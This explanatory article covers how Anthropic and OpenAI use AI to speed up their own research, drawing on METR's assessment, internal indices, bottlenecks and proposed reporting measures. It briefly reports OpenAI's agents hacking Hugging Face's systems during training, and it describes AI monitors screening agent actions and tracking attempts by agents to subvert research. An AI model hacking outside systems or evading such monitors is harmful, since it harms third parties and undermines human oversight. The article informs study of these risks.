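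The rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, so the original code clearly contains plenty of waste. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up of real training. In METR's trial on the NanoGPT contest, where people had already removed most of the waste, the best agent gained about 1.5 per cent. Because the test stays the same, the results are good evidence that Claude is improving at this kind of work, but weak evidence about how much faster Anthropic can train its own models.

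### What it means for Claude to "lead"

The 26 per cent comes from an Anthropic prototype called the R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does all of it with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. Mint also reports that over 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5.

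A company could get very different speed-ups from the same index values. Suppose a project has 26 per cent of its work at AL4, 64 per cent at AL3 and 10 per cent below that, measured by how long each part would take without AI. If AI cuts the AL4 work to a tenth of that time and the AL3 work to 60 per cent, the project goes about twice as fast. But if directing and checking the AI uses up all the time saved at AL3, the project goes only about 1.3 times as fast.

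The jump from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months may also make the underlying change look more sudden than it was, because a task is counted only once it reaches AL4. If many tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the model would have raised them all to that level.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI chose the definition and took the measurements itself. It found that people had to help with over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks, which is compatible with the claim because the definition includes human direction. An intervention could be anything from a short hint to rescuing the task.

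By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organization was using agents that would cost an outside customer more than $600 a day. This figure measures what goes into research, so an agent that keeps retrying a hopeless experiment can add as much to it as one that finds a better training method. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its available computing power had also grown significantly.

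Researchers at OpenAI used to ask other teams for help when their experiments failed. Posts in one of the main channels for such questions have declined, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. A researcher who gets an answer from an agent in minutes doesn't have to wait for a colleague, and the colleague can do something else. But researchers may also learn less from one another. One Anthropic employee said each small favour between colleagues creates "a little mutual awareness", which disappears when people ask Claude instead.

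### How much faster is the whole company?

Anthropic staff think AI has made them much faster. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they could without AI. By October, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, because staff answered informal polls with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

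METR had criticized an earlier survey for similar reasons. Anthropic used the survey in a February 2026 report on the risks of its models, and METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the sample size, the framing of the questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

Anthropic's estimates for the company were much lower than its employees' estimates for themselves. In August 2026 it said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

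METR studied Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October, and published its assessment on 5 November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the main findings. METR found that scores for released and unreleased models on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

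METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster and so did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though with much uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

This result need not contradict what Anthropic said in August, because a company's pace can double within a year without AI accounting for the whole increase. Suppose the pace rose from 100 to 190 and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase. Without that additional help, the pace would have been 118, so AI made the company about 1.6 times as fast. This calculation leaves out the help that AI was already giving before October 2025, so the full effect of AI is probably somewhat larger.

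### Why eight times the code doesn't give eight times the progress

Suppose a research project takes 100 days: 40 to write and fix code, 40 to run experiments, and 20 to choose what to try and check the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the project takes 5 + 40 + 20 = 65 days, which is about 1.5 times as fast.

The researcher has 35 days left over and can use them to write other code, such as small tools and repairs that nobody had time for before. Lines of code can then rise eightfold while finished research rises much less. Employees who say they are 12 times as productive may also be thinking mainly of tasks where AI helps a lot, and forgetting the days they wait for an experiment to finish.

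The index uses benchmark tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other work. According to Infobae, METR also thinks that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. METR judges that other causes played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025, so some of it may not last.

### A higher rate or self-sustaining acceleration?

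The scores of three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training between July and October 2026, fit a higher rate of improvement better than a single jump in level. The public models' scores alone could fit a single jump when the company introduced Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of improvement before and after, but Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models make this reading hard to defend.

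Self-sustaining acceleration would require the rate of improvement to keep rising while staff and computing power stayed the same. METR's estimate does not test this, because it compares two periods in which outside inputs were growing. Even if AI alone had doubled the pace, the feedback factor could still be below one, since a factor of 0.5 is enough to double the flow of improvements that staff start. A doubled pace is therefore compatible with the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that the loop is still below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

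Some commentators expect the rate to keep rising. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's automation index and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the trend covers a short period, and the remaining tasks may be the hardest to automate. Progress also may not speed up in proportion to the share of work automated.

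METR found no important bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, so it sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It isn't confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed data. Outsiders can't check the finding because Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version.

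### Where the work now waits

The companies describe several bottlenecks that can slow progress without stopping it. One is choosing what to research. Anthropic identified 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and showed several Claude models the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The best model's proposal was judged better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

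Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher did badly. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, the best model would win about 42 per cent overall, so replacing the researcher would make the decisions worse. A researcher who could tell when to take Claude's advice would do better than either alone.

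Anthropic argues that poor judgement may matter less than it seems, because most AI progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. In one experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential, while two researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

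The progress from extra research labour also depends on how many useful ideas are left. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* considers a company whose researchers make training four times as efficient each year. If they miss most of the possible gains, ten times as many researchers might find ten times the gains. If they already find most of the practical ones, automation might speed up progress by only 20 per cent.

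Computing power limits how many ideas a company can test. Anthropic's staff now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so someone has to decide which to drop. *On Recursive Self-Improvement* describes allocating computing power inside AI companies as a slow process of argument and internal politics, which would be harder to automate than coding. Like the warehouse managers who lobbied to keep their warehouses, a team has good reason to argue for its own project even if another would help the company more.

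Anthropic reports that human code review has also become a bottleneck for its engineers, and it has added an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change. In a test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that people had missed and that later caused failures of the company's website.

Supervising the agents takes even more checking. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. One monitor screens each action before it happens, and another flags about 100,000 records of agents' work a week for further automated review. People see only about 50 of the most serious cases. If a person needed an hour for each flagged record, reading them all would take 2,500 full-time staff. The company has avoided that bottleneck by relying on one AI system to choose which of another's work people should see.

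OpenAI adds that a failure at any point can hold up the whole process. Researchers have to design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to run it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and combine it with everything else in the final model. Michael Kremer's model, in which the quality of each task multiplies the value of the others, fits this description well. For example, an agent that writes excellent code adds little if nobody notices that the test was wrong.

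### When safety stops the work

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI stopped some of its training because it could no longer continue safely, although it had the staff, chips and models to do so. Its agents had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from the scores its attempts receive) on the latest models it planned to release. The computing power used for this kind of training fell sharply while teams adapted to the new rules.

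On 7 August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted it to more secure research systems. Over the next week, the chips assigned to models of Astra's class fell by a further 59 per cent, but the chips assigned to other models rose by 17 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline.

These percentages imply that, of every 100 chips in the training that OpenAI analysed, about 25 were used for Astra-class models before the new restrictions and 10 afterwards, while the number used for other models rose from 75 to 87. Total use fell by only about 2 per cent, so the restrictions mostly moved work to other models. They may still have slowed the feedback loop, because the strongest model would usually help most in developing its successor.

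A company can ease this bottleneck by making its systems more secure, but the work takes time. Most of the chips that ran Astra-class experiments between 20 July and 6 August were used to test safety and security improvements. Faster research may also bring the next restriction sooner, because new models reach dangerous abilities earlier.

Several leaders have since asked the industry to slow down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed with his own appeal on 12 September. METR's data ended less than seven weeks later, too soon to show whether his appeal had a lasting effect, but METR estimated Anthropic's pace in October at about double the earlier rate.

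Anthropic says a company that wants a slowdown might still not begin one, because a less careful rival could take the lead if it paused alone. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, but AI training is much easier to hide than missile silos. The groups involved in the iron ore mines likewise might all have gained from an agreement but couldn't rely on one another to keep it.

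### What developers should report

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, how this affects progress, and whether people can still supervise it. They think companies could start fairly easily with three: the number of researchers, how the company divides its computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, instead of wages.

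Each measure is ambiguous by itself. For example, the share of spending that goes to chips rises when AI replaces researchers, but also when experiments get bigger. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to combine several measures. If a company used AI for more of its important decisions while defects in AI-generated work were rising, that would be more worrying than either trend alone.

They also define an oversight gap, the difference between how much supervision the research needs and how much it gets. Faster research can widen this gap because it produces more work to check and leaves people with less hands-on knowledge of that work. To track the gap, companies could record how researchers spend their time, what agents have permission to do, and how often agents try to subvert the research. They could also study past defects to find out why reviewers missed them, though this takes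 more effort.

Economists need somewhat different data to estimate the strength of the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Lines of code and hours of agent time don't measure any of these.

Companies have reasons to keep the best evidence secret. After METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the removal in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's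 work harder to check. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, which could publish industry-wide totals. That would protect each company's methods, but the public would still have to trust whoever had seen the original reports.

Even good measurements won't slow anything unless someone has decided how to respond to them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that neither Anthropic nor the other company it discusses has said what values of its automation measures would trigger limits. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic has promised its own analysis of where it stands.

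Another proposal would require companies to wait before using a new model for AI research, which would directly lengthen each round of the loop. If a developer started using a better model for its research every four months, a two-month wait before each one could cut the number of rounds from three a year to two. The company could check the new model during the wait, but would have to keep using the older one for research.
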